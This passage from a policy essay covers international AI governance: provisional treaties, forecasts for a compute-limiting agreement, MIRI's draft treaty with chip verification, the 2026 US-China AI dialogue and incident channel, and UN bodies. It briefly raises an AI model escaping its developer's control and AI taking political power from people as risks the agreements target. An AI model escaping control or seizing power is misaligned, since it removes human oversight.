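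Governments can shorten the legal stage by applying a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated that way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. This would help in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. However, a government can usually abandon provisional terms more easily than ratified ones.

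### Risk awareness moments

Governments may not start negotiating costly limits until they are worried enough about AI. In 2023 the researcher Oliver Guest introduced the term "risk awareness moment" for the point at which the relevant people fear extreme risks from AI so much that drastic measures become possible. A warning shot or gradual persuasion could bring about such a moment.

Guest left open whether the moment would come early enough to be useful. Another forecaster took up that question the same year, considering policymakers in the United States and China but not public opinion. The agreement, called CHARTS, would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous goals, verify compliance with inspections and records kept on the chips, and keep AI chips from countries that did not join. The forecaster estimated how long each step would take and compared the total with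 the time left before the agreement would stop being useful. The forecaster estimated a 40 per cent or greater chance that enough time remained.

The forecast gave a 44 per cent chance that American policymakers were already having a risk awareness moment in 2023, and a slightly better than even chance that Chinese policymakers were. In a separate scenario where the moment was still two or three years away, it gave a 60 per cent chance of one by 2026. Negotiations would then take about four years. Once they ended, the agreement would have a 70 per cent chance of entering into force within six months. Working oversight would take another 6 to 12 months, or as little as one to three months with good preparation.

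CHARTS could become useless if AI stops depending on large amounts of compute, if it takes political power from people, or if societies come to rely on it too heavily to accept limits on it. The forecaster thought this heavy reliance could well develop about two years before transformative AI, meaning AI that raises world economic growth above 20 per cent a year.

These numbers are mostly one person's judgement, and the date of working oversight depends heavily on how long negotiations take. The forecaster first guessed one to two years of negotiations, then adopted Guest's estimate of four because Guest had studied the question more closely. If a risk awareness moment came at the end of 2026, four years of talks would mean working oversight in late 2031 or the first half of 2032. With good preparation and one to two years of talks, it would come between mid-2028 and late 2029.

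If American policymakers did have such a moment in 2023, it did not last. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An election can bring in people who never shared the concern, so treating the moment as permanent is a weakness in the concept.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming Trump-Xi summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that two months later in Shenzhen, Trump said of strong regulation, "Frankly, I won't allow that". The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian wrote after the summit, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), that the policy window had opened and that both governments were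 willing. But it hoped for shared definitions and rules for reporting incidents, which are far from drastic. With less than a month of 2026 left, drastic measures still do not look possible in Washington.

### What can be ready in advance

New START and the Chernobyl conventions were reached quickly because much of the work had been done beforehand. In a November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues at MIRI tried to do some of that work for an AI agreement. The draft includes a full treaty text with commentary on precedents, a list of steps that governments and others could take now, and a series of stages leading to the final agreement.

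Several features of the draft would save time. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and the council would stay small so that it could change the terms quickly. The council could revise the limits on training after the agreement took effect, so negotiators would not need to find the ideal limits beforehand. Inspectors would at first rely on continuing physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring to build into them.

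Intelligence agencies and police would begin the search for chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would also interview researchers to check compliance with the ban on dangerous research. The two governments would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt those countries' AI projects.

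A text like this can save months of drafting, but governments would still have to negotiate what each side gives up. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry, exposing some secrets and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. The halt might last for decades. Both Cold War blocs also belonged to the agency that produced the guidelines behind the Chernobyl conventions, whereas this draft comes from an American organisation that campaigns for a halt, so Chinese officials would probably want to rewrite much of it.

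Work on verification may be more useful, because governments could use the same equipment for many different agreements. They can also install the equipment before a treaty is in force, as they did with the nuclear test sensors.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's account of the talks of 20 to 23 September, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, held the first exchange during those talks, and agreed to hold the next by the end of November.

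The two governments described this outcome in different terms. The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese ministry's account and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both call it artificial intelligence.

The White House did not define what would count as an incident for the new communication channel. The term might cover a model that escapes its developer's control or a cyberattack, or it might cover only threats to national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Chinese negotiators told the account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so they planned to take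 up specific questions in November. The account said they should decide which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant in their "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance reported. Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, on 24 November with a photo caption that still described the next round as set for that month. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round before the month ended.

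The understanding on military AI is also vague. In remarks quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke only of major military operations. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Part of the idea was not new, since Xi and President Biden had agreed two years earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

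None of these steps binds either country under international law. A government that failed to report an incident, or let a weapon act without human approval, would break only a political promise, though it could suffer diplomatically. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, seems to prefer this. According to Stan, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

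The trade talks give some idea of how fast these two governments can move. By May they had a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and in September the Chinese ministry reported a consensus on it. In late November they still had not completed the cuts, and AsiaOne expected them to be left to the leaders' December meeting, seven months after the framework. Yet cutting tariffs on farm and consumer goods requires no inspectors and threatens nobody's security. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would nearly quadruple in seven months.

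Tying AI to trade could help, because each side has something to offer in return for restraint. But disputes over other issues could then disrupt the AI talks, as missile deployments disrupted the START I talks. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the extended trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it again.

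### The United Nations and calls to slow down

The United Nations has moved more slowly but includes more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's effects and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose obligations on a government, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

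A scientific panel can still help governments reach a treaty. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and adopted a climate convention in 1992, two years after the panel's first report. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would double 13 times over a similar four-year period.

Some people in the AI industry want to slow development so that safety work and governments can keep up. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, several company heads backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that American law make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

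The Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing down. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The employees' letter and the company heads' statements are not binding. Amodei's proposal would bind American companies if Congress passed it, but not China. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is also shorter than any negotiation in the table of treaties.
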